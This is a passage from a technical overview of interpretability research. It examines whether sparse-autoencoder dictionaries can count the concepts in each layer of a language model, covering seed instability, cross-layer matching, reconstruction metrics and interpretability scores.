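Another approach is to measure intrinsic dimension, which doesn't require a dictionary. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent coordinates needed to describe the activations around a given point. A curled sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of two, even though it sits in three-dimensional space.

We can estimate the number of dimensions a set of points occupies from the distances between them. In d dimensions, the number of neighbours within a distance r grows as r^d, so reaching twice as many neighbours means going 2^(1/d) times as far. That is 1.41 times as far in two dimensions but only 1.07 times in ten. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) used this relationship in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* to measure five 32-layer models. They took 50,000 short passages from each of three text collections and kept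 the last token's activation at every layer.

In four of the five models, the dimension rose at layer 6 or 7 (a relative depth of about 0.2) and had mostly fallen back by layer 20 (about 0.6). In OPT-6.7B, the peak lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five models had a second peak near the end, which was as high as the first in OLMo-7B and smaller in the others.

When Cheng and colleagues ran the models on text with its words in random order, the dimension stayed low at every layer. Untrained models had no peak either. The peak therefore seems to come from processing language, not just from passing vectors through many layers.

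Still, intrinsic dimension can't stand in for a concept count, because it is closer to the number of things that can vary at once. The activations have 4,096 numbers each, but their intrinsic dimension was only on the order of ten, and a language model surely has more than ten concepts. In the earlier example, the three directions for French, code and legal text fit in a two-dimensional plane. If exactly one of a thousand concepts were active on each token, with varying strength, the activations would lie along a thousand lines, and their intrinsic dimension would be one almost everywhere.

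Probes in the same study suggest another reason to doubt that concepts simply build up with depth. Around the peak, probes came close to their best scores at detecting scrambled or incoherent sentences, but were much worse at predicting sentence length than in earlier layers. They were also worse at identifying which words a sentence contained, although this partly recovered in later layers. The models lost some easily readable properties while gaining others, so the total could have risen or fallen.

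### Latents for school subjects

Sawmya and colleagues counted something closer to what most people would call concepts. They ran about 26,000 exam questions through Pythia-12B and trained dictionaries of 512 latents in which one latent fires per question. They kept the latents whose automated descriptions passed a test on ten further examples. They matched these latents to subjects such as physics, history and law by comparing their descriptions with the subjects' names.

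Most subjects followed a "disappear-and-return" pattern. Their latents fired strongly in the first three layers, almost stopped firing in the middle layers, and fired again at the last layer. History and business disappeared after layer 3, while 3–4% of philosophy latents stayed active until about layer 11.

The history latents were probably inactive for 30 layers because Sawmya and colleagues took each dictionary from one layer and applied it to the others. It would be surprising if the model stopped representing history while answering history questions. Concept directions change with depth, so a latent from layer 2 can be inactive at layer 15 even if layer 15 represents the same concept along a different direction. Consistent with this, the dictionaries from layers 10 and 15 were most active near the layers they came from. The return of activity in the last layers may still be real, because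 it fits the recovery of information about individual words that Cheng and colleagues found.

The counts are also rough. The published list has 29 latents for philosophy and three for history, so 3–4% of the philosophy latents is roughly one latent. The matching was loose enough that "Natural Phenomena and Processes" counts towards biology, chemistry, physics and mathematics, and "Free Radicals and Psychoanalysis" counts towards chemistry. With only 512 latents, the dictionaries could find broad subjects at best.

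### What does a wider dictionary add?

Perhaps a wide enough dictionary would list everything in a layer, and the count would stop growing. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes two early results on what extra width adds. Templeton and colleagues found latents for individual chemical elements in a larger dictionary that were missing from a smaller one, which suggests that rarer concepts need more width. But a wider dictionary can also split one latent into several, which is called feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found that a latent for base64, a way of writing data as plain characters, split into one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text.

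Leask and colleagues developed a test, called stitching, to separate new latents from split ones. They add a latent from a wide dictionary to a narrow one and check the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the narrow dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the narrow dictionary already covered that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so for GPT-2 small they counted a latent as new if its direction had a cosine below 0.7 with every direction in the narrow dictionary, which predicted the test result fairly well.

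One study compared dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents at layer 8. In the larger dictionary, 657 latents, including one for the phrase "make sure", counted as new because they didn't resemble any in the smaller one. So the smaller dictionary had missed a lot. The other 879 latents, more than half of the larger dictionary, resembled ones the smaller dictionary already had.

Widening a dictionary can also merge concepts. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary could have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger dictionary could have nine, one for each combination of colour and shape, and use only one. Training favours the nine combined latents because it rewards using fewer latents per token, even though the model still has only six properties.

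To see whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a second dictionary, called a meta-SAE, on the directions of the first. It described 49,152 latents using 2,304 more basic ones, about four for each latent. The Einstein latent, for example, broke down into science, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words starting with E. They then gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to pick the latent from five options. The model was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

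We could therefore count either 49,152 or 2,304 concepts in this layer, and neither count is obviously wrong. The smaller set can't fully replace the larger one, because the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. Leask and colleagues studied just two models and no very large dictionaries, and they are unsure whether a correct set of units exists. They advise trying several widths and using whichever suits the task.

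Better reconstruction also can't show whether deeper layers hold more concepts, because a dictionary can reconstruct activations perfectly without helping us understand the model. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per token could reach zero error by having a separate latent for every possible activation.

### Different random seeds

A dictionary's contents also depend on chance. Training starts from random numbers set by a seed, and a different seed can lead to different latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two dictionaries of 32,768 latents on an MLP in Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the seed. They paired latents across the dictionaries to make the overall match as close as possible, and counted a latent as shared if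 its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's. The two dictionaries shared only 42% of their latents. Dictionaries of 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

Even with nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in each dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. That is roughly 11,500 unmatched latents per dictionary, or 103,000 in all. Adding the shared latents brings the total to at least 124,000, almost four times as many as any one dictionary contains. Many of the unmatched latents were hard to interpret, but some had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

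The earlier *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) was more reassuring, reporting that training was robust to the choice between two seeds at layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 small. Paulo and Belrose point out that earlier studies used smaller dictionaries and an L1 penalty instead of TopK. In their own tests, overlap fell as dictionaries got wider, and the L1 penalty gave more overlap than TopK even at the same sparsity. Similar scores across seeds also don't guarantee the same latents, since two dictionaries can reconstruct activations equally well in different ways. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the same point in its subtitle, "Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility".

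In a larger experiment, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 latents on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2 (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*). On average, a latent had about a 75% chance of reappearing in a run with a different seed. This is well above the earlier 42%, but the model, site and width were different, and the matching rule was looser because it compared only decoder directions.

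Few latents were close to that average, as most came back either in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing the stable latents damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen to allow for how rarely the unstable ones fire. The unstable latents mostly responded to surface details such as word fragments and punctuation.

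Taken together, the unstable latents covered much the same part of activation space in every run, but each run divided it up differently. Suppose one run finds the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another finds (0.67, −0.33, 0.67), (0.67, 0.67, −0.33) and (−0.33, 0.67, 0.67). Both sets span the same three-dimensional space, but no direction in one has a cosine above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so none would match at a threshold of 0.7.

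### Comparing layers at fixed settings

These results cast doubt on the idea of one true number of concepts, but dictionaries can still reveal differences between layers. If two dictionaries have the same width and L0 and come from the same kind of site and the same text, a large difference in how well they work probably comes from the activations. Gerasimov and colleagues' findings support this, because the latents that matter most for reconstruction are also the ones that recur.

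One could also compare how many latents at each layer are stable across runs. This would leave out latents that appear only by chance, although the count would still depend on width. Gerasimov and colleagues built new dictionaries from the latents that recurred most often across runs. After brief further training, these dictionaries explained almost as much variance as normal ones.

Holding the settings fixed is hard. TopK lets the researcher set L0 directly, but its latents depend more on the seed. With a sparsity penalty, L0 is an outcome of training, and the same penalty can produce different L0 values at different layers. Lieberum and colleagues rescale the activations before training because their size can vary by several orders of magnitude between layers and sites. They also train several dictionaries at each site with different penalties, so a researcher can compare curves of error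 against L0 instead of a single pair of dictionaries that happen to differ in sparsity.

Training should continue until every layer converges, which may take more tokens for early layers. Using several seeds also helps, especially near the ends of the model, because Paulo and Belrose found that overlap between seeds was almost constant across the middle layers of Pythia-160M but lower in the early layers and the last one. A difference between two middle layers is therefore easier to trust than a difference between the middle and either end, where most of the measures change.

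## How many concepts are counted again at the next layer?

Adding up the latents from every layer counts many concepts more than once, because much of what one layer writes into the residual stream is still there several layers later. The share of repeats depends on how a match is defined. Fewer than half of the latents in GPT-2 small have a near-copy in the next layer by a strict test. Concepts in the later layers of Gemma 2 2B seem to last for about five layers. Even two dictionaries for the same layer don't match fully, so any count of distinct concepts is rough.

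### Why neighbouring layers overlap

Suppose the MLP in layer 4 detects French and adds 2 units of a French direction to the residual stream. Those 2 units remain in the stream after layer 5 unless layer 5 cancels them. A dictionary trained after layer 5 has to reconstruct them, so it needs its own French latent, and so do the dictionaries after layers 6 and 7.

*Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from GPT-2 small. Each of the first six layers has a latent for panic or fear, and each of these latents correlates at 0.96 or higher with one in the next layer. Such latents take up dictionary entries without adding information.

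Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, measured how much the residual stream itself changes between neighbouring layers in six Pythia models. They subtracted each layer's average activation, then took the cosine between a token's activations at the two layers. The cosine was higher in larger models. Larger models may therefore have more concepts that repeat from one layer to the next, as well as more layers for them to repeat in.

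### Three ways to match latents

The method that takes the least compute is comparing decoder directions. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, match a latent to the one in another dictionary whose direction has the highest cosine similarity to its own. This requires only the dictionaries' weights, not any text. But Balcells and colleagues note that the same concept may have a different direction a few layers later, and that the method doesn't use information about when the latents fire. They tried this method briefly, found the results unpromising and used correlations instead.

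To correlate latents, a researcher runs text through the model and checks whether two latents fire on the same tokens with similar strength. Balcells and colleagues did this with 10 million tokens for every pair of latents in neighbouring layers of GPT-2 small, which is more than six billion pairs. Most latents fire so rarely that even this much text gives little evidence about many pairs. Between layers 4 and 5, 86% of pairs fired together ten times or fewer.

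*Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) uses permutation matching, which pairs every latent in one layer with exactly one in another so that the total squared distance between their weights is as small as possible. Activations grow with depth, and so do the thresholds that latents must pass to fire. The method therefore multiplies each decoder direction by its latent's threshold before matching, which gives the directions realistic lengths. This improved the matches, as judged by a language model that compared the latents' descriptions.

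The matching method can change the count even when the dictionaries are the same. Suppose layer 5 has latents for French and code, and layer 6 has latents for French verbs and French nouns. Nearest-direction matching can link both layer 6 latents to French, which makes two repeats. Permutation matching can link only one of them to French and has to pair the other with code. Someone reading the descriptions would reject the pair with code and count one repeat.

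*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that two latents can have the same direction but never fire together, or have perpendicular directions but always fire together. The proof is about dictionaries at a single site, but the same mismatches could occur between layers.

A latent can split into several that share its direction but fire on different inputs. If one of these parts carries a share s of the original's squared activation, its activation similarity to the original is √s. With four equal parts, each similarity is only 0.5, so a test that compares activations would probably count one lost latent and four new ones. A test that compares directions would count four repeats.

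The count depends on the threshold as much as on the method. Balcells and colleagues chose a correlation of 0.95 by showing an experimenter pairs of latent descriptions and narrowing the threshold until the two meanings seemed equivalent. GPT-3.5 wrote the descriptions, which were often wrong, so the threshold is approximate. In one of their examples, a latent for long number sequences has a correlation of 0.82 with a latent for phone numbers in the next layer, so a threshold of 0.8 would count the second as a repeat of the first.

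### Carried over, combined or specialised

Balcells and colleagues found that, at a threshold of 0.95, more than half of the latents in GPT-2 small appeared or disappeared at each layer, and that this share rose to 80% in the later layers. They suggest that earlier layers may build features that the model uses later and then drops.

A latent could also seem to disappear because the next layer's dictionary failed to learn it. To check, the researchers looked for the missing latent's direction in the part of that layer's activation that the dictionary had failed to reconstruct. They found no sign of it, and suspect that these latents had split or merged with others.

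Some new latents look like logical combinations of old ones. A layer 2 latent for Estonia resembles an AND gate, because it almost never fires unless two layer 1 latents also fire, one for the Baltic region and one for place names, especially in Estonia. A latent for the word "Life" resembles an OR gate, because it fires whenever either of two earlier latents does. Other latents become more specific with depth. A layer 2 latent responds to "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, while a related one in layer 4 responds mainly to evidence in court. It is unclear whether the court latent should count as a new concept or as part of an old one.

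These links are correlations. When the researchers switched off individual latents, the effect on the next layer tended to be larger for more similar pairs, but the relationship was weak.

In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026), Droste, Adriano and colleagues tested causes more directly in Pythia-160M. They looked for cases where a latent in the stream after layer 7 and a latent in layer 8's MLP output together predicted a latent in the stream after layer 8. Removing the MLP latent strongly changed the predicted latent in 38,125 cases. In 88.0% of those, neither source latent had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with the predicted latent. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 still left 62.1% without a match.

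In Gemma-3-4B, the same two figures were 53.6% and 18.9%, but Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked candidates there. These are shares of causal links, and one latent can take part in many, so they don't measure the share of latents that are repeats. They show that a latent can have a new direction and still depend on concepts the model already had.

The latents that persist most clearly seem to be simple ones. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compared the descriptions of matched latents in neighbouring layers and found an average similarity of 0.682 for the most persistent pairs and 0.157 for the least persistent. Nearly all the most persistent pairs responded to a single token, such as the name "Cruz" or "Scott". If this holds more widely, adding up the counts from every layer overstates the number of simple concepts more than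 the number of abstract ones.

### Evidence from Gemma 2 2B

Balagansky and colleagues matched latents across the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, using Lieberum and colleagues' 16,384-latent dictionaries. A language model rated the descriptions of matched latents as having the same meaning, possibly the same meaning or different meanings. Almost none had the same meaning in the first layers, but the number rose after layer 10. From layers 10, 12 and 20, the similarity declined gradually and remained significant for about five layers. A concept in the later half of the model could therefore be counted about five times in a total across layers.

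The poor matches in early layers may come from the dictionaries, so we can't conclude that early layers share few concepts. The dictionaries' L0 is 102, 108, 141, 59 and 125 in layers 0 to 4, but stays between 68 and 83 from layer 5 to layer 24. When Balagansky and colleagues chose dictionaries with more similar L0 values, the matched latents predicted the next layer's activations better.

Laptev and colleagues traced latents backwards through the same model. For each latent in the stream after a layer, they found the closest direction in the previous layer's stream, in the MLP output and in the attention output. They then ran text through the model and checked which of the three matches was active on the same token:

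| Active matches | Likely origin of the latent |
|---|---|
| Previous stream only | Carried over |
| Previous stream and a sublayer | Carried over and processed by this layer |
| One or both sublayers only | New at this layer |
| None | Unexplained |

In the first six layers, many latents were unexplained. From layer 16 onwards, the share of carried-over latents rose, and after layer 18 fewer latents came from the MLP alone. Laptev and colleagues infer that later layers form fewer new features. Removing a later latent's closest match switched it off more often than removing one chosen at random from the five closest, so the matches reflect some causal influence.

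This seems to contradict the GPT-2 result, where turnover was highest in the later layers, but the two studies counted differently. Balcells and colleagues counted every dictionary entry once and required a correlation of 0.95. Laptev and colleagues counted the latents active on sampled tokens, which gave common latents more weight, and they accepted the closest direction as a match even if it wasn't very close. The models also differ in size and depth, so with all these differences we can't tell whether repeats generally become more or less common with depth.

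### One dictionary for all layers

Lawson and colleagues avoided matching by training a single dictionary, called a multi-layer SAE, on the residual stream at every layer. They treated the activation at each layer as a separate training example. A latent therefore has the same direction throughout the model, and one can look at which layers it fires in. For five Pythia models, dictionaries with 64 times as many latents as dimensions and 32 active latents per activation explained 89–92% of the variance.

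The researchers expected a latent to switch on at some layer and stay on. To test this, they measured the variance of the layer numbers at which each latent fired. Suppose a latent in a five-layer model fires at layer 2 on half of its tokens and at layer 4 on the other half, so the variance of its layer numbers is 1. If activity in the whole model is spread evenly over the five layers, the total variance is 2, and the latent's variance is 50% of the total. But the latent fires at only one layer on any single token, so its variance within each token is zero.

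Across tokens, the layer at which the average latent was active had a variance of 54% to 88% of the total, and this share was broadly higher in larger models. On a single token, the variance was only about 1–10% of the latent's variance across tokens. Lawson and colleagues conclude that a latent is often active at only one layer for a given token, but that the layer differs between tokens.

A latent with low variance in layer number on a single token can still fire at several layers in a row. In a 24-layer model with evenly spread activity, the total variance is about 48. If a latent's variance across tokens is 80% of that, and 5% of the latent's variance remains on a single token, the variance on that token is about 1.9. This is close to the variance of 2 for a latent that fires equally at five consecutive layers. The average could also come from many latents that fire at one layer and a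 few that fire at many. That explanation fits the paper's example prompt better, because most latents there fired at a single layer.

A concept can also stay in the stream after its latent stops firing. The dictionary keeps only the 32 strongest latents at each layer, so a latent for French could drop out when later layers add stronger concepts.

Another possibility is that layers represent the same concept along different directions. Lawson and colleagues tried to correct for this with learned transformations that bring each layer's activations closer to the form they take at the last layer. They expected latents to become active at more layers. Latents did spread over somewhat more layers on single tokens, but the share of variance across tokens fell to around 40%.

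A multi-layer SAE doesn't reveal the number of distinct concepts either, because the researchers still choose its width.

### A rough count of distinct latents

We can estimate how much repeats inflate a total with a simple formula. Let M be the number of live latents per layer, L the number of layers and p the share of a layer's latents that match one in the layer before. The first layer contributes M latents, and each later layer contributes (1 − p)M new ones:

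distinct total = M(1 + (L − 1)(1 − p))

For a model with 26 layers and 16,384 live latents in each, adding up the layers gives 425,984. If p is 0.7, which is an assumption and not a measurement, only 139,264 of these are distinct. Each 0.1 increase in p lowers the distinct count by 40,960.

The closest thing to a measured value comes from Balcells and colleagues. Their results put p just below 0.5 in much of GPT-2 small and at about 0.2 in the later layers. The model has 12 layers, and each dictionary has 24,576 latents, which the table treats as all live:

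| Case | p | Plain sum | Distinct total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 layers of 16,384 latents | 0.7 (assumed) | 425,984 | 139,264 |
| GPT-2 small, early value used throughout | 0.5 | 294,912 | 159,744 |
| GPT-2 small, later value used throughout | 0.2 | 294,912 | about 240,800 |

By this measure, between 160,000 and 241,000 of GPT-2 small's latents are distinct, or 54–82% of the plain sum. A looser threshold would raise p and lower both numbers.

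The bigger problem is that p reflects differences between dictionaries as well as changes in the model. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared dictionaries of the same width but with different limits on the number of active latents. At a cosine of 0.7 or more, 76% of latents matched at a width of 512, but only 50% at a width of 32,768. Changing the random seed also leaves many latents unmatched. If we trained 26 dictionaries of 16,384 latents on one layer and each shared half its latents with the one before, the formula would give about 221,000 distinct latents, even though every dictionary describes the same activations.

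Before comparing neighbouring layers, a researcher should therefore measure the share of matches between two dictionaries at the same layer as a baseline. If the share is 50% at the same layer and 45% at the next one, most of what looks new at the next layer probably comes from differences in training. The baseline has to use the same matching method as the comparison between layers, so a researcher can't use the cosine figures above to correct the correlations from GPT-2 small.

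The formula also compares only neighbouring layers. If a latent is missing from layer 7 but returns at layer 8, the formula counts it twice. A long chain of close matches can also connect latents that have little in common. If a direction turns randomly at each layer, with a cosine of 0.9 between one layer and the next, its cosine with the starting direction is about 0.35 after ten layers, but the formula would still count the whole chain as one concept.

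### Concepts spread over several layers

Removing repeats doesn't help with cross-layer superposition, where no single layer writes the whole concept. *fmxcoders* (2026), a study of dictionaries that span layers, describes several MLPs building one feature by acting in parallel on the residual stream.

Suppose the full direction for French is (2, 0). The MLP in layer 4 writes (1, 2) and the MLP in layer 5 writes (1, −2), which add up to it. A dictionary for each MLP's output would have a latent for that MLP's part. The cosine between the two parts is −0.6, so no matching method based on directions would pair them. Each part has a cosine of only 0.45 with the full direction. At a matching threshold of 0.7, a researcher who also included the residual stream after layer 5 would count three concepts instead of one.

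Using only the residual stream, as Templeton and colleagues did, reduces repeated counting but doesn't eliminate it. After layer 4 the stream contains (1, 2), and after layer 5 it contains (2, 0). These vectors point in different directions, so the half-built concept and the finished one are counted separately. The count may also miss the concept entirely if each part is too weak for a dictionary to give it a latent.

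It is hard to tell a concept that several layers build together from one that persists across layers. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a clear case of repetition, in which one cross-layer latent could replace a chain of seven latents in successive layers. It also describes latents from a crosscoder, which can remove such duplicates. Many of these latents contribute to most layers, and their directions drift with depth. Cross-layer superposition would produce this pattern, but so could an early layer forming a concept that later layers only amplify.

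## Are the concepts found in deeper layers as good?

Dictionaries from deeper layers are not clearly worse than those from early ones, though the comparison depends on whether we want a dictionary to reconstruct activations accurately, to have latents that people can understand, or to pick out directions that the model uses. Reconstruction is often best in the very first layers, but after that it depends at least as much on training choices as on depth. There is little evidence that latents become much harder to understand with depth. Deleting a latent tends to change the output more in later layers, although part of that trend may come from how researchers test it.

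### How well can a dictionary reconstruct each layer?

In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), He, Wang and colleagues trained dictionaries at every layer of Qwen3-1.7B, a 28-layer open model from Alibaba. They measured explained variance and delta loss, which tracks the damage to the model's predictions.

Explained variance was substantial at nearly every layer, but the effect on predictions varied much more between layers. With dictionaries for the residual stream or the MLP output, the model kept most of its performance in the first two layers, lost much more at layers 2 to 4, and then lost gradually less from layer 5 to the last layer.

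He et al. suggest, but didn't test, that the first layers encode simple local features, that layers 2 to 4 mix features more strongly, and that deeper representations are more stable. Part of the later improvement could simply be because errors in later layers pass through fewer layers before the output. An error at layer 5 passes through 22 more layers, each of which can make it worse, while an error at the last layer passes through none. But this can't explain the good results in the first two layers, where errors pass through even more layers.

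Raising the dictionary's target L0 from 80 to 160 barely changed explained variance but generally improved the predictions. A researcher who looked only at explained variance would have missed both this improvement and the drop at layers 2 to 4.

The study also found that attention dictionaries preserved predictions worst. Lieberum and colleagues had instead found the largest delta loss in the residual stream, and McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, found the same in the newer Gemma 3 models. So a ranking of sites from one family of models may not hold for another.

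Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, compared three layers of the 32-layer Llama-3.1 8B, using the same width, L0 and amount of training at each. Layer 5 had the highest explained variance (0.713), followed by layer 25 (0.697) and layer 15 (0.681). Their main interest was in reusing stored activations, so they also varied the training at layer 15, which lets us compare the effect of depth with the effect of other choices:

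| What changes | Settings | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 5, 15, 25 | 0.713, 0.681, 0.697 |
| Width | 16k, 32k, 64k, 128k | 0.653, 0.681, 0.703, 0.720 |
| Training tokens, at width 128k | 128 million, 640 million, 1.28 billion | 0.673, 0.711, 0.720 |
| L0 and activation function | 32 with TopK, about 100 with JumpReLU | 0.681, 0.763 |
| Type of text | Mathematics, Python code | 0.667, 0.716 |

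JumpReLU sets a latent to zero unless its value exceeds a learned threshold. The difference in that row probably comes mostly from the higher L0, but the experiment can't separate the effect of L0 from that of JumpReLU.

The three layers differ by only 3.2 percentage points, less than the spread in any other row. If one team trained a 16k dictionary at layer 5 and another trained a 128k dictionary at layer 25, the later layer could easily look better for reasons unrelated to depth. Three layers are also too few to show the shape of the curve, and a sharp drop at layer 2, like the one in Qwen3-1.7B, would not appear.

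A fairer comparison would estimate how well each layer could be reconstructed with unlimited width and data. Koriagin and colleagues fitted a formula of this kind:

explained variance = E∞ − A·D^(−α) − B·N^(−β)

Here D is the width and N is the effective number of training activations, with repeated activations counting for less. Both subtracted terms shrink as D and N grow, leaving the ceiling E∞. They fitted the formula only at layer 15, where the ceiling at an L0 of 32 is 0.760, above the best measured score of 0.720. Fitting E∞ at every layer would help separate layers that are hard to reconstruct from layers that just need a larger dictionary.

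In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) report a much larger difference. They used Lieberum and colleagues' dictionaries of 16,384 latents for the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, choosing the one with an L0 closest to 100 at each layer. On their prompts, the unexplained share of variance ranged from 0.06 at layer 0 to 0.53 at layer 22.

These figures are the extremes of 26 layers, so they show the trend at its steepest. They also include layer 0, which Koriagin and colleagues left out. Layer 0 is probably the easiest to reconstruct because the residual stream there is still close to each token's starting vector, so a dictionary can reconstruct it well with latents for individual tokens. In GPT-2 small, 91% of the latents that respond to a single token are in layer 0, according to *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*.

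The choice of test text also matters. Li and Subramani's prompts were sums, logic puzzles, multiple-choice questions and sentences with two names, but the dictionaries were trained on text like Gemma's general training data. A dictionary trained mostly on ordinary prose may have no latent for what the model computes while reading "47 + 63 =". Such gaps might matter more in later layers, where the stream holds more of the model's intermediate results. Running ordinary text through the same dictionaries would show how much of the rise comes from the prompts.

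### A few very large activations can hide the error

Explained variance can also mislead because variance is spread very unevenly across tokens and dimensions. In many models, a few tokens (often including the first one in a text) have enormous values in a few dimensions, called massive activations. Early MLPs write these values into the residual stream, where they cause attention heads to attend more to those tokens.

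Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models lay along a single direction. A dictionary that reconstructs this direction well gets a high score even if it does badly on everything else. If w is the direction's share of the variance, the error on the rest is about

FVU outside the direction ≈ reported FVU / (1 − w)

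This matters for comparisons across depth because w changes from layer to layer. In the 24-layer Pythia-1.4B, the dominant direction holds 93–94% of the variance at layers 3 and 12 but 11% at the last layer. Suppose dictionaries at layer 12 and the last layer each leave 1% of the variance unexplained. Outside the dominant direction, the layer-12 dictionary leaves about 14% unexplained and the last-layer dictionary leaves 1.1%. Their reported scores are equal, but the last-layer dictionary is far better at reconstructing most of what the model represents.

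Delisle and Tan's own dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance while leaving 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

Not every score has this problem. In Llama-3.1 8B, the direction holds 97% of the variance, but only 3% without the first token. Koriagin and colleagues' scores of about 0.7 are too low to be inflated this way, because a dictionary that reconstructed such a direction well would score at least about 0.97. In Lieberum and colleagues' dictionaries for Gemma 2, the error outside the direction was close to the reported error, so massive activations probably don't explain the rise that Li and Subramani found.

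The Qwen models are more of a concern. In Qwen Scope, another set of Qwen dictionaries, Delisle and Tan found that the error outside the direction was typically 98.8 times the reported error. When they removed the largest 0.8% or so of activations, the two errors became almost equal.

Massive activations might therefore be part of the reason explained variance in Qwen3-1.7B stayed high at layers 2 to 4 while predictions got worse. If they first appear around those layers, they could keep explained variance high even as the dictionary misses more of the rest of the activations. But in other models they persist into the middle layers, so they wouldn't explain why predictions improved again from layer 5. Reporting the error outside the dominant direction at each layer would test this explanation.

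Delisle and Tan's remedy, which they call bypass, subtracts the dominant direction before training and adds it back to the reconstruction afterwards. With the same number of active latents, this reduced the error on the rest of the variance by 0.8–33.9%, depending on the model. Part of the gain comes from freeing up latents. On tokens with massive activations in three of the models, an ordinary dictionary used about 63 of its 64 active latents for directions that overlapped with the dominant one.

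### Are later latents harder to understand?

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write descriptions of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, and the descriptions tended to score worse in later layers. But neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the result may not carry over to latents.

McDougall and colleagues scored latents at four layers of Gemma 3 1B. A language model read some texts on which a latent fired and some on which it didn't, then wrote a description of the latent. The model then had to use that description to pick out which texts in a new, shuffled set made the latent fire. They emphasise frequency rather than depth, reporting that latents that fired more often were slightly less interpretable.

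A comparison between layers should account for how often each latent fires. Two dictionaries with the same width and L0 have the same average firing rate, but one might have a few latents that fire on a large share of tokens and thousands that hardly ever fire, while the other spreads activity more evenly. If later layers had more latents that fire often, their average score could fall even if latents with the same firing rate were equally clear at every depth.

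Interpretability seems less sensitive to training choices than reconstruction. McDougall and colleagues found that wider dictionaries and higher L0 improved reconstruction without much effect on interpretability. Koriagin and colleagues found that interpretability scores at layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B stayed high even when dictionaries were trained on so few activations that reconstruction clearly suffered. This makes interpretability easier to compare between layers, but it also makes a high score a poor guide to how much of the layer the dictionary captures.

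#### Latents that describe the output

The usual test may underrate late latents, because it relies on descriptions based only on the texts where a latent fires. Suppose a latent near the end of a model fires whenever the next word is likely to be "Paris". It might fire after "the capital of France is" and after "the Louvre is a museum in". Someone who sees only these texts might describe it as a latent for French landmarks. That description would fail on many new texts, even though the latent has a clear meaning, which is that it makes "Paris" more likely as the next word.

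We can look for this with the logit lens, which feeds a latent's direction straight into the model's final output step to see which token it promotes most. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* did this and found that 89% of single-token latents promote the same token that makes them fire, compared with only 12% of other latents. So for most latents, we can't tell what they promote from the token they fire on most strongly.

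This suggests that researchers should describe late latents by their effects as well as their inputs before concluding that they are less interpretable. It doesn't show that the other 88% are mainly about the output, since a latent for legal text wouldn't be expected to promote one particular word.

#### Readable latents in a random model

A high interpretability score may not show that the model has learned anything. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on transformers with random weights. Automated interpretation scored the resulting latents about as highly as latents from trained models across layers.

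Even a model with random weights gives every token its own starting vector, and the residual stream carries that vector forward. A dictionary can therefore find a latent for "Cruz" at many depths, and a language model can easily describe it. The latent is real, but it reflects the input text rather than anything the model computed.

The finding shows that the usual score can't distinguish a latent for a word from a latent for an idea the model had to learn, not that dictionaries for trained models contain only trivial latents. This problem with the score could be worst in the first layers of a trained model, where single-token latents are concentrated. If early latents scored 0.8 and late ones 0.7, the late ones could still be more informative about the model.

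Testing a version of the same model with random weights at every layer would provide a baseline. Other measures do distinguish trained models from untrained ones. For example, Cheng and colleagues measured intrinsic dimension and found no peak in untrained models.

### Does the model use latents from every layer?

A latent can be readable and still make no difference to the model. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* tested this with latents that respond to a single token, because there it is clear what the latent should stand for. It chose latents whose directions closely matched the model's starting vector for some token. Wherever such a latent was active, it subtracted the latent's contribution from the residual stream:

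h′ = h − f·d

Here f is the latent's activation and d is its direction. The study then measured the change in the token's logit, the raw score the model gives a possible next token before turning scores into probabilities. For comparison, it did the same with other latents from the same dictionary that had similar activation strengths.

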